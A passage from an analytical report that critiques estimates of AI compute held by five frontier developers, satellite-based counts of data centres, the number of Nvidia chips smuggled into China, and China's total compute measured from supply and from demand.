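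OpenAI rounded its figures to the nearest 0.1 GW. This hardly matters for 1.9 GW, but 0.2 GW could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW, so rounding alone could make the 2023 estimate wrong by 25%.

Epoch AI also estimates OpenAI's compute from its spending on cloud compute, which was reportedly $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. It converts these annual totals into a rate of spending at the end of each year and divides by the price of renting a chip. This gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million, which is 6% below the estimate from power. The methods agree less well for the end of 2024, for which the same comparison gives 506,000 H100e from spending and 384,000 from power. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI stated its capacity for those dates, whereas the spending method requires an assumption about how spending was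 spread over the year.

Estimating compute from rental payments also requires a price that matches the contract. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, presumably Blackwells equivalent to about 280,000 H100e. That is around $4.50 per H100e-hour. Epoch AI assumes $1.20 to $1.50 for Meta's cloud contracts at the end of 2025. Dividing Google's payments by that older price would overestimate the compute it had rented by a factor of three or more.

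### Five developers compared

The same approach, adapted to the evidence available for each company, gives figures for five developers at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Median, H100e | 90% interval | Known to within | Main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 1.3 | what the disclosed power covers |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 1.6 | its share of Google's chips |
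| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 1.4 | a power figure from a competitor |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 1.6 | its share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 1.2 | how much of a new cluster was running |

SpaceXAI's interval is narrow because most of its chips were in the two Colossus data centres, and company statements give firm numbers for them. The main uncertainty is whether part of a second cluster at Colossus 2 was already running on 31 December. Epoch AI gave a slightly lower median of 615,000 H100e when it announced the dataset.

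The estimate of DeepMind's compute is the product of three factors: the chips Google owned (4.98 million H100e), the share of those that were running (69%) and DeepMind's share of the running chips (46%). Their 90% intervals correspond to multiples of about 1.17, 1.26 and 1.45. Combining these with the rule for independent factors gives 1.59, which matches the published interval. Uncertainty about DeepMind's share accounts for 63% of the variance. If Google disclosed that share, the combined multiple would fall to about 1.33, and DeepMind's compute would be known almost as well as OpenAI's.

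There is little evidence about DeepMind's share of Google's compute. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. But the cloud business also runs Gemini, DeepMind's main model, for corporate customers, so some of that half should count toward DeepMind's share. SemiAnalysis estimates that DeepMind's training uses about 40% of all Google's compute. If both figures were right, only 10% would remain for advertising, search and consumer use of Gemini, which seems too little.

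Epoch AI also looks at an item in the accounts of Google's parent company, Alphabet, that consists mostly of shared AI research. It came to $16.8 billion in 2025, compared with the $19 billion OpenAI spent on research and development. This suggests that DeepMind is a very large user, but the item also includes salaries and legal costs, so it isn't enough to determine DeepMind's share.

The figure for Anthropic is less certain than its interval suggests. It starts from the 1.4 GW in OpenAI's memo, about three quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. But Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025. If its compute were proportional to its spending, it would have had about 730,000 H100e, below the bottom of the interval. Spending may understate Anthropic's compute, because it uses many Amazon and Google chips that are cheaper to rent and may have added most of its capacity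 late in the year. A count of known sites supports the higher figure. Two Amazon data centres probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100e of Trainium chips, and it also rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs from Amazon and Google.

Cloud companies also run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers. The Anthropic figure includes this compute, roughly 10% of its total, because Anthropic pays for it. The OpenAI figure probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, which could increase it by as much as 25%. With those chips included, OpenAI might have had up to 2.2 million H100e.

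OpenAI probably had more compute than DeepMind, but the chance is only about 60% if the two estimates are independent and roughly lognormal. This is weak evidence for a policy that depends on identifying the largest user. A policy that applied to every developer above 500,000 H100e would cover all five.

Together the five developers had about 6.1 million H100e, or about 38% of the roughly 16 million sold by the end of 2025. That share is consistent with You's argument that frontier labs do not use most of the world's AI compute, but the five estimates count only running chips, while the sales total includes chips not yet installed. If chips take three months to install, about 12 million H100e were running at the time, and the five developers used about half of them. The rest went to uses such as advertising, recommending posts and videos, and other companies' AI models.

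All these figures are already out of date. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. By mid-2026, SpaceX had around 1.4 million H100e at its two Colossus sites, and Anthropic's lease left at most 1.1 million of that for SpaceX's own lab.

### Counting data centres from above

Analysts can also look for the buildings that house the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled public data on more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Epoch AI now maintains a database of fewer, larger data centres and estimates each one from physical evidence. Its researchers find a site through news reports, company announcements or satellite images, then look for permits and measure the equipment outside the buildings.

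Cooling equipment is the most useful thing to measure, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat:

power of computing equipment = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

A satellite image of a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model uses this to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

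Most results are less exact. Where another estimate of a site's power exists, the cooling model's figure is between 77 and 118% of it. Epoch AI expects an estimate for a single site to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The model depends on identifying the cooling equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers at first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 GW, far too much for the building. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, although a single one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

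Converting a site's power into compute requires knowing the type of chip. If the owner hasn't disclosed it, Epoch AI infers it from what the company was buying about a quarter before the building opened. The type makes a considerable difference. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, is the largest by power at 1,037 MW, but its Trainium chips provide only 818,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 has 1.11 million H100e on 946 MW.

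In late November 2026, the database covered 96 sites with 15.1 GW of computing equipment, or 19.6 GW including cooling and other overheads. Its coverage of the world's AI compute has grown quickly but is still incomplete. *Largest AI Data Center* put it at 26% in March 2026, when the sites held 5.2 million H100e. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44% in September, and Epoch AI estimated 46% in early December, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%.

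The missing half is probably mostly in ordinary data centres that the database doesn't cover. The database concentrates on large sites, mainly in the United States, and on those that opened in 2024 or later. Many data centres below 100 MW are too small to attract attention but may together hold a lot of compute. Chips without a known location or owner therefore can't be assumed to be a secret stock, although their total limits how large one could be.

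The coverage figure also gives an estimate of the world total. The largest sites provide around 1,000 H100e per megawatt, so the 96 sites probably hold about 15 million H100e. If that is 46% of the total, about 33 million were running worldwide, close to the earlier extrapolation of 32 million sold by September. Epoch AI calculates the coverage from its own estimate of chip sales, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

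The sites provide an independent lower limit, because their power estimates come from images and permits instead of revenue. If the sales estimate were more than about double the true figure, these 96 sites alone would hold more chips than the world had bought. The sites can't rule out an estimate that is too low, because buildings nobody has examined could hold any number of additional chips.

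## Estimating smuggled chips from the cases that were detected

Nvidia's accounts show roughly how many chips it sold, but not how many reached China in violation of US export rules. Estimates of that number start from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have uncovered, then allow for undetected ones. Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate in April 2026. It estimated the total twice, once from chips that went missing outside China and once from sales inside China. Its combined figure for smuggling through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

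### The alleged cases

The first estimate, which Epoch AI calls the diversion side, starts with a list of twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 282,000 H100e. The list excludes attempts that are known to have failed, so it would leave out shipments like those Malaysian customs has seized, which were worth over $25 million by October 2026 according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*.

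Two cases account for 89% of the total. In one, US prosecutors accuse people linked to the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a company that sent them on to China. Epoch AI converts this to 141,000 H100e. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, which leaves 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100e, unaccounted for. This gap is sensitive to small errors in either count. For example, a 5% error in the import count would change it by nearly 14%.

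Most of these allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against confusing two figures in the Supermicro case. Prosecutors describe purchases of $2.5 billion, but the shipments they specifically say went to China were worth about $510 million. Other passages in the indictment suggest that at least half of the servers arrived, so Epoch AI assumes between half and all of them did. The lower half of that range looks plausible given a later case in Taiwan, in which 74 of 130 servers (57%) eventually reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*.

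Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips were smuggled. The governments involved haven't settled the question either. In November 2026, Malaysia's prime minister said there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved chips out of the country, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. But The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026) reports that his trade ministry was investigating the company's local subsidiary and said it had never cleared the subsidiary.

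A simplified version of the calculation takes the middle of each range:

| Step | H100e |
|---|---|
| Supermicro case: 75% of 141,000 | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed: 50% of 111,000 | 56,000 |
| Ten smaller cases, counted in full | 30,000 |
| Subtotal | 192,000 |
| After a general discount for inaccurate reports (80% accurate) | 154,000 |
| Divided by a detection rate of 25% | about 610,000 |

Epoch AI's full model gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The table's result is about 15% higher, perhaps because the full model also discounts the smaller cases. The Megaspeed allegation alone has a large effect on the table's result, which falls to 435,000 if none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China and rises to 790,000 if all of them did.

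### Where the detection rate comes from

Epoch AI gives two ranges for the detection rate, 10 to 80% and 10 to 60%. The discounted 154,000 H100e in the table would imply a minimum total of about 190,000 with the first range and about 260,000 with the second. By the rule for independent factors, the detection rate accounts for about 90% of the variance in the diversion estimate with the 10 to 80% range, and about two thirds with the 10 to 60% range.

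Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI says that the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) influenced the rate it chose. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling has an element of financial fraud. It also argues that when investigators catch a repeat offender, they learn about earlier deals. The Supermicro indictment fits this argument, since it covers purchases over two years.

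The comparison with tax evasion is doubtful, though. A tax authority can audit a random sample of taxpayers to see how much evasion its normal checks miss, but nobody can inspect a random sample of Chinese data centres. American enforcement is also thin. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, report that the US export control agency had six officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and that Chinese law and a bilateral agreement reportedly limit its investigations inside China. Such limited enforcement suggests a lower detection rate than for domestic tax evasion.

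A single detection rate also hides the difference between large and small schemes. Suppose investigators find 60% of the chips in schemes as large as the top two and 10% of the chips in smaller ones. The 252,000 H100e in the two large cases imply 420,000, and the 30,000 in the small cases imply 300,000. The total is 720,000 and the overall rate is 39%. If investigators find only 3% of the chips in small schemes, the total roughly doubles to 1.4 million. Most of the uncertainty would then be about small schemes, which account for only about a tenth of the detected chips.

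The detection rate also depends on how investigators looked, so a rate taken from court cases would be useless for a list compiled from public records. C4ADS (2026), a research group that searches such records, found 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total, according to Diario TI. At the prices in the Supermicro case, 660,000 H100e would be worth almost $12 billion, so this search would have found about 0.1% of that value. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

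Cases also continue to surface after an estimate is published. In October 2026, the US Justice Department announced an arrest over servers worth more than $300 million that had allegedly gone to China in 2023 and 2024. At $25,000 per H100e, the price in two of Epoch AI's older cases, that is about 12,000 H100e. Epoch AI's estimate already allows for undiscovered cases. Finding one raises the detection rate along with the count, so the total should increase only if the discovery was bigger than expected. Adding these servers to the list and still dividing by a 25% detection rate ignores this, and would raise the total by about 38,000 H100e after the discount for inaccurate reports.

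### Counting sellers in China

Epoch AI's second estimate, based on resale, multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. The evidence comes mostly from reporters. In mid-2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25, while the New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, because there was less reporting on seller numbers that year.

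Volume per seller is much less certain. Some sellers had dozens of chips a month, one described orders of 200 or 300 at a time, and another a single order of 2,000. Epoch AI's 95% interval is 204 to 12,000 chips per seller per year, and its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 1,560. At that volume, 75 sellers would sell about 118,000 chips a year.

Not all smuggled chips pass through these sellers, because some companies arrange their own imports. Epoch AI guesses that sellers handle 57 to 96% of the chips, with a median of 82%. Dividing 118,000 by 0.82 gives about 144,000 chips for 2024. This estimate uses the median seller's volume, but the total depends on the average. If volumes are lognormal, the average is about 2,700 chips a year and the same calculation gives about 250,000. Most of the difference comes from a few very large sellers, about whom reporters know least.

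The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of restricted chips entered China in the three months after the United States banned H20 sales in 2025, and that one company sold almost $400 million of them. Epoch AI therefore allows for larger sellers in that period. Its estimate from resales is 700,000 H100e for the two years, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Three ways to combine the two estimates

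A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and find a buyer in China, so the estimates from both sides are of the same total. To combine them, Epoch AI repeatedly draws a total from each side and averages the two, giving more weight to the diversion side. A high draw from one side is often averaged with a low draw from the other, so the averages vary less than either estimate does. Epoch AI acknowledges that the averaging also raises the median, to 660,000, because both distributions have long upper tails.

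The narrower interval is hard to justify. If one calculation gives 200,000 chips and the other gives 1.4 million, at least one is badly wrong, and neither produced the average of 800,000.

A mixture avoids this. For each repetition it picks one of the two sides at random and keeps that side's draw, so the result preserves the full range of both. A third option is to treat the two sides as independent measurements and give more weight to the more precise one. If both sides are roughly lognormal, the three methods give these results:

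| Method | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging the draws, as published | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Mixture | about 600,000 | 190,000–1.9 million |
| Independent measurements | about 600,000 | 270,000–1.3 million |

The two sides aren't independent, because their lists share five cases and rely on the same newspapers. The mixture is the safest choice because we don't know which side is closer to the truth.

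The choice affects how confident anyone can be in a minimum. Epoch AI writes that the true total is "almost certain" to be higher than 300,000, but its own combined distribution gives about a 6% chance that the total is lower, and the mixture gives about 15%.

### What the overlap between two lists could reveal

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate a detection rate from data instead of borrowing one. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If they later catch 80 fish and 20 have marks, then about a quarter of the fish in the lake are marked and the lake holds about 400. In general,

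total = number on list A × number on list B ÷ number on both lists

For smuggling, list A could be the chips in court cases and list B the chips that reporters found on sale in China. The share of list B that also appears on list A is an estimate of the share of all smuggled chips that appear in court cases.

Epoch AI doesn't attempt this calculation, but its two tables provide the numbers for it. The diversion list has 282,000 H100e and the resale list has about 53,000. The five cases on both lists account for about 9,200, which gives an estimated total of 1.6 million. However, 44,000 on the resale list come from the Financial Times report, and Epoch AI cannot tell how many of those were also part of the Supermicro case. The estimate falls to about 480,000 if half of them were, and to 282,000 if all of them were, which would mean that the diversion list was complete.

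Even with a well-measured overlap, the formula works only if being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other. Suppose there were 1,000 deals, and that prosecutors and reporters each found 200. If they searched independently, about 40 deals would be on both lists and the formula would correctly give 1,000. But reporters learn about some deals from indictments, and prosecutors learn about some from news stories. If that raised the overlap to 100, the formula would give only 400. Large deals also increase the overlap because both groups are more likely to find them. The estimate can also be too high if the lists cover different parts of the market, such as server orders and single cards, because fewer deals will then be on both.

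A better version would use serial numbers. In November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte traced a rack of 72 restricted chips in a Shanghai data centre to a buyer in Malaysia, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). If investigators could trace a few hundred separate purchases this way, the share from cases they already knew about would directly estimate the detection rate. They would have to count purchases rather than chips, because all 72 chips in the rack came from the same sale and so amount to one observation.

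### Why the public estimates agree

Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Part of their evidence was a set of 132 online listings in China. Where sellers gave a number, server listings averaged around 1,200 chips in stock and single-card listings around 400. The listings implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but two brokers could easily advertise the same chips, and Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable.

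The same team's first paper, CNAS (2023), predicted that a determined effort would smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year, with a 50% chance of more than 12,500 in 2024. The later median is 11 times as high. The true number for 2024 is still unknown, so it is unclear whether the forecast was too low or the later estimate is too high.

ChinaTalk published its estimate in 2026. For 2024 it used the CNAS figure, and for 2025 it ran a similar simulation of its own.

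| Estimate | 2024, H100e | 2025, H100e | Both years, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

The first two rows differ for 2024 even though they start from the same count of chips. Epoch AI, which made the conversion in the first row, treats about a third of the CNAS chips as older A100s. ChinaTalk treats them all as equal to H100s, which makes its estimate 36% higher. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 30% more chips than ChinaTalk but 54% more H100e, because it assumes that a larger share of the chips were Blackwells.

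The three medians for each year are within a factor of about 1.5 of each other, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk's total contains the CNAS figure. Epoch AI's resale side takes its number of sellers for 2024 and its volume per seller from CNAS, and Epoch AI says the CNAS model strongly inspired it. All three estimates rely on the same handful of newspaper investigations, so if those reporters overestimated the market, every estimate would be too high. Epoch AI's diversion side is the most independent part, since its largest case comes from an indictment in March 2026, long after the CNAS paper.

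That indictment also shows how much one new case can change the estimates. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e before the Supermicro news and 312,000 after it, because the analyst raised the lower bound. The increase of 72,000 H100e, or 30%, equals about half the compute in the alleged scheme. An estimate that already allowed enough for undiscovered cases should have risen less, so either the first estimate was too low or the analyst raised the second too much.

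ChinaTalk's interval for 2025 is also surprisingly narrow. It extends by a factor of 1.8 either way, compared with 2.6 for Epoch AI, although both had much the same evidence. To get a range for the two years together, ChinaTalk adds the lower ends of the annual intervals and does the same with the upper ends. That is correct only if the errors for the two years are perfectly correlated. It makes the combined range too wide, which may partly offset the narrowness of the 2025 interval.

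### Customs records and a figure in gigawatts

Trade statistics offer evidence that doesn't depend on reporters or prosecutors. Two countries should record roughly the same trade between them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 finding that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports there. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so importers there have less reason to hide them than exporters in Malaysia do.

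The gap is $3.2 billion. At $15,000 to $25,000 per H100e, roughly the range in Epoch AI's list of cases, that would buy 130,000 to 210,000 H100e. One country would then account for a fifth to a third of the 660,000 estimate, which makes totals near the bottom of the intervals harder to believe. This figure can't be added to the others because the same chips may appear in the Supermicro or Megaspeed case. The gap is also weak evidence of smuggling, because ordinary trade statistics often disagree, for example when goods only pass through a country or when customs offices value them differently, and some of the servers may have had no AI chips. Epoch AI says only that the data are "consistent with" smuggling on this scale.

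The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2026 that a much larger amount, more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia hardware, had reached China, Tom's Hardware reports. It doesn't give the number of chips or explain what the power figure covers. If the figure covers only the chips, 1.5 GW is equivalent to about 2.1 million H100e if they are all H200s, or about 3.8 million if they are all B200s. If it also covers servers and other computing equipment, the total could be as low as 1.0 million H100e.

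That lowest reading is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate, but the higher readings are not. SemiAnalysis's figure probably includes most of 2026, and ten more months of smuggling at the 2025 rate would have raised Epoch AI's median to about 1.06 million. Until SemiAnalysis publishes its calculation, its figure is mainly a reason to take the upper half of Epoch AI's interval seriously.

Press reports can also change an estimate when they repeat it. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models* credits Epoch AI with estimating that about two million chips entered China covertly in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's April report gives 466,000, with an upper limit of about 1.1 million. Those 466,000 chips and the 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally add up to nearly two million, so Fernholz's figure may combine legal and smuggled imports.

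### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia has long denied that smuggling is significant. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives* quotes the company's earlier position that "there is no evidence of chip diversion". By October 2026 Nvidia had softened this position, with a spokesperson saying that investigations had found "insignificant diversion", less than half of one percent in recent court cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

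Nvidia knows more than any outsider about who bought its chips, but it has strong legal and commercial reasons to give a low number. Its percentage is plausible on the narrowest reading of the evidence, since the $510 million of servers that prosecutors specifically say went to China equals 0.4% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for its 2025 fiscal year. The chips in all the allegations on Epoch AI's list account for about 2% of the compute Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

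Court cases also include only detected smuggling. If 0.5% of Nvidia's chips were in court cases and investigators detected 25% of smuggled chips, the smuggled share would be 2%, or about 260,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 5%.

The spokesperson also called smuggling "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's domestic compute. But 5% of Nvidia's sales is a lot for a country with far fewer chips than the United States, and Epoch AI's median estimate would be about a third of all the AI compute in China.

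## Estimating China's compute from supply and from demand

To judge how much the smuggled chips matter, we need an estimate of the rest of China's compute. In 2026, two ChinaTalk analysts made separate estimates. Aqib Zakaria added up the chips China could have obtained, and Nick Corvino worked out how many would be needed for the work that Chinese AI systems do. They didn't share their numbers until both had finished, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. Zakaria thought the match suggested they were on the right track. Corvino more cautiously wrote that they might both be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

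### Adding up the supply

Zakaria's total has four parts:

| Source of compute | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Compute rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

As he did for smuggling, Zakaria adds the lower ends together and the upper ends together to get the interval for the total. If the errors in the four parts were independent, the interval would be roughly 2.2 to 4.1 million. Some of the errors may even offset each other, because a chip that a Malaysian cloud company bought can't be both in China and in Malaysia for Chinese customers to rent.

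Huawei accounts for 78% of the Chinese-made compute, with about 600,000 of its Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the faster 910C. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but they are so slow that they add only 70,500 H100e.

Converting Huawei's chips to H100e is less certain than Zakaria's figures suggest. He counts a 910C as 0.77 H100e, close to what its specifications imply. But *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that the chip reached only about 60% of an H100's performance in tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Using 60% would reduce the total by about 110,000 H100e.

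### Working back from demand

ChinaTalk's demand estimate starts from what Chinese companies and users do with AI. Corvino's calculation has four steps:

1. He estimates that inference of all kinds, from chatbots to video recommendations, keeps 237,000 H100e running around the clock.
2. He divides this by a utilisation of 55%, because chips that serve users are less busy at night and operators keep some spare for busy periods. This gives 431,000 H100e.
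3. He estimates that Chinese developers use 298 million H100e-hours a year for training. If a training cluster works for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each chip provides 2,336 hours, so the country needs 128,000 H100e for training.
4. He adds the two to get a minimum of 558,000 H100e. He then divides by 20%, his estimate of the share of China's whole fleet in operation at any moment, to get 2.8 million.

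The evidence for the first step is thin in places. The largest item is 50,000 H100e for businesses that connect their own software to a model. Corvino bases it on OpenAI's disclosure that about 200 organisations each use more than a trillion tokens a year and about 9,000 use more than 10 billion. Together they use at least 290 trillion tokens a year, which would take about 41,000 H100e running all year at his assumed speed of 0.8 million tokens per H100e-hour. He then adds other American providers, partly by intuition, and sets Chinese demand at 40% of the American total. He is least confident in the other 45,000 H100e he assigns to surveillance, military and industrial systems.

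Corvino's speeds also vary widely. He estimates that 300 million casual users, each using 1,000 tokens a day, need only about 1,000 H100e. That implies 12.5 million tokens per H100e-hour, about 16 times the speed he uses for businesses. Some difference is reasonable, since casual users probably get smaller models, but the choice of speed greatly affects the total.

China's use of tokens rose from just over 1 trillion a day at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end, according to the Fujian government (2026). Processing 100 trillion tokens a day would take 5.2 million H100e at the slower speed and about 330,000 at the faster one. The slower speed can't be right for the whole country, because it would require more compute than the top of Zakaria's interval. Even at the faster speed, text alone would need about 40% more compute than the 237,000 H100e that Corvino allows for all inference.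 This doesn't prove that his figure is too low, because the official count may include tokens that models only read, which take less computing time. But the figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two before he makes any assumption about idle chips.

DeepSeek's disclosure that its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU-hours to train gives the training estimate a firmer starting point. The chips were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Corvino raises this figure by half, because he thinks Chinese labs have reasons to understate their compute. His national total equals about 70 training runs of that size a year. He reaches it by assuming several large runs at each of five major companies and adding smaller labs, state projects, failed runs, and models for video and self-driving cars.

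### Idle time counted twice

Corvino seems to count idle time twice. He divides 558,000 H100e by whole-fleet utilisation, which he defines as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment. But the 558,000 already includes idle chips, because he enlarged the inference figure to allow for them and included the training cluster, which is idle for eight months of the year.

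By his own definition, he should divide only the compute that is at work. That is 237,000 H100e for inference plus an average of 34,000 for training (298 million hours spread over the 8,760 hours in a year), or 271,000 in total. ChinaTalk doesn't make this calculation, but it halves the result:

| Whole-fleet utilisation | As published (558,000 ÷ utilisation) | Recalculated (271,000 ÷ utilisation) |
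|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

The published total also conflicts with Corvino's own range for utilisation. If China had 2.8 million H100e and only 271,000 were in use, utilisation would be 9.7%, just below his minimum of 10%.

Dividing 558,000 by the 20% would be correct if it were the share of China's chips in service, with the rest in transit, in storage or waiting for installation, but so low a share is hard to believe. China's official AI capacity grew 2.8-fold in the year to June 2026. At that rate, installation would have to take about 19 months for only a fifth of the chips to be in service, whereas Epoch AI assumes a delay of at most six months for American companies. With a delay of three months, 78% of the chips would be in service, and the demand estimate would fall to about 720,000 H100e.

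The share may also be low because some Chinese data centres have few customers, or because chips break or lack working software. Corvino bases his 20% on conversations and the range other people use, so he has no measurement that would show which definition is right.

### When agreement is evidence

Two estimates support each other when they measure the same quantity, draw on separate sources, and contain no factor so uncertain that it could explain away the difference between them. ChinaTalk's estimates best meet the second condition, because Zakaria used company filings, smuggling cases and reports about data centres, while Corvino used user numbers, token volumes and training runs.

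The two estimates probably don't measure the same quantity, though. Zakaria's total includes 1.03 million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad. Corvino's list of workloads seems to include work on rented chips too, since he counts ByteDance's and Alibaba's workloads regardless of where they run. But he then divides by the share of chips that China has bought, and calls the result China's chip stock. Without the rented compute, Zakaria's total is 1.8 million H100e. Corvino's published figure is 54% higher, and the recalculated 1.4 million is about 25% lower.

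The whole-fleet utilisation is also uncertain enough to hide almost any difference between the two estimates. A value between 10 and 30% would have let Corvino match any supply estimate from 1.9 to 5.6 million H100e, which covers nearly all of Zakaria's interval. Changes in utilisation have the most effect at the low end. Raising it from 10 to 11% would cut Corvino's total by about 500,000 H100e, while raising it from 29 to 30% would cut the total by only 64,000.

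The two estimates were closer than the precision of either method would suggest. If both methods were unbiased and their ranges were true 90% intervals, the estimates would fall within 2% of each other only about one time in 30. An analyst should therefore be no more impressed by a 2% difference than by a 30% one.

It would be better to use the two estimates to calculate utilisation, then check the result against other evidence. If China owns 1.8 million H100e and an average of 271,000 are in use, utilisation is 15%. If the total should include rented compute, utilisation is about 10%. Electricity bills or records from a few large Chinese data centres could test these figures. If they showed that 40% of the fleet was in use, either Corvino would have missed more than half of the work or Zakaria would have counted far too many chips.

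### Compute rented abroad

Compute rented abroad is the largest of Zakaria's four parts and the hardest to estimate. He simulated it using a range for each known cluster. The biggest unknown was ByteDance's cluster with Oracle in Johor, but he had confirmed chip counts for a few smaller facilities. He then multiplied the result by a factor to account for undiscovered rentals. This factor plays the same role as the detection rate in a smuggling estimate, and neither has been measured.

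Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* sets an upper and a lower bound instead. The upper bound starts from about 20 million H100e sold worldwide since 2022. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't run clouds leaves 16 million, removing the chips that American AI labs use leaves 11 million, and sorting out the smaller buyers leaves about 9 million available to rent. King dates the 20 million to the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's total didn't reach that level until March 2026, so her upper bound fits spring 2026 better.

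Chinese companies could rent 9 million H100e only if nobody else rented any, but American start-ups, banks and universities use the same clouds. King's lower bound of 670,000 comes from journalists' reports of Chinese rentals, and she thinks the true figure is probably close to it. Her lower bound is about 7% of the rentable compute, and Zakaria's median is about 11%. The missing factor is therefore the share of cloud capacity that goes to Chinese customers. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud companies for that share, and none would tell him.

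Even 670,000 isn't a firm minimum, because reports of a deal often appear before the chips are running. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 for access to 15,000 B200 chips in Japan. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, the deal provides about 38,000 H100e, so it would take about 18 deals of that size to reach King's lower bound and 27 to reach Zakaria's median. Customers also reserve capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years, some of it in buildings that don't exist yet, so an analyst who adds up contracts has to check how many of the chips are already in use.

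Because the rentals are legal, prosecutors have no reason to investigate them, so indictments will not reveal their size. But they would be much easier to count than smuggled chips, because cloud companies know who their customers are. A rule requiring the companies to report those customers would replace Zakaria's simulation with something close to a real count.

Chinese developers seem able to use chips rented abroad for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. Zakaria doubts that large runs are possible this way because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but during training, chips mostly exchange data with others in the same building, so the distance to China hardly matters. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

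### Huawei's output in 2025

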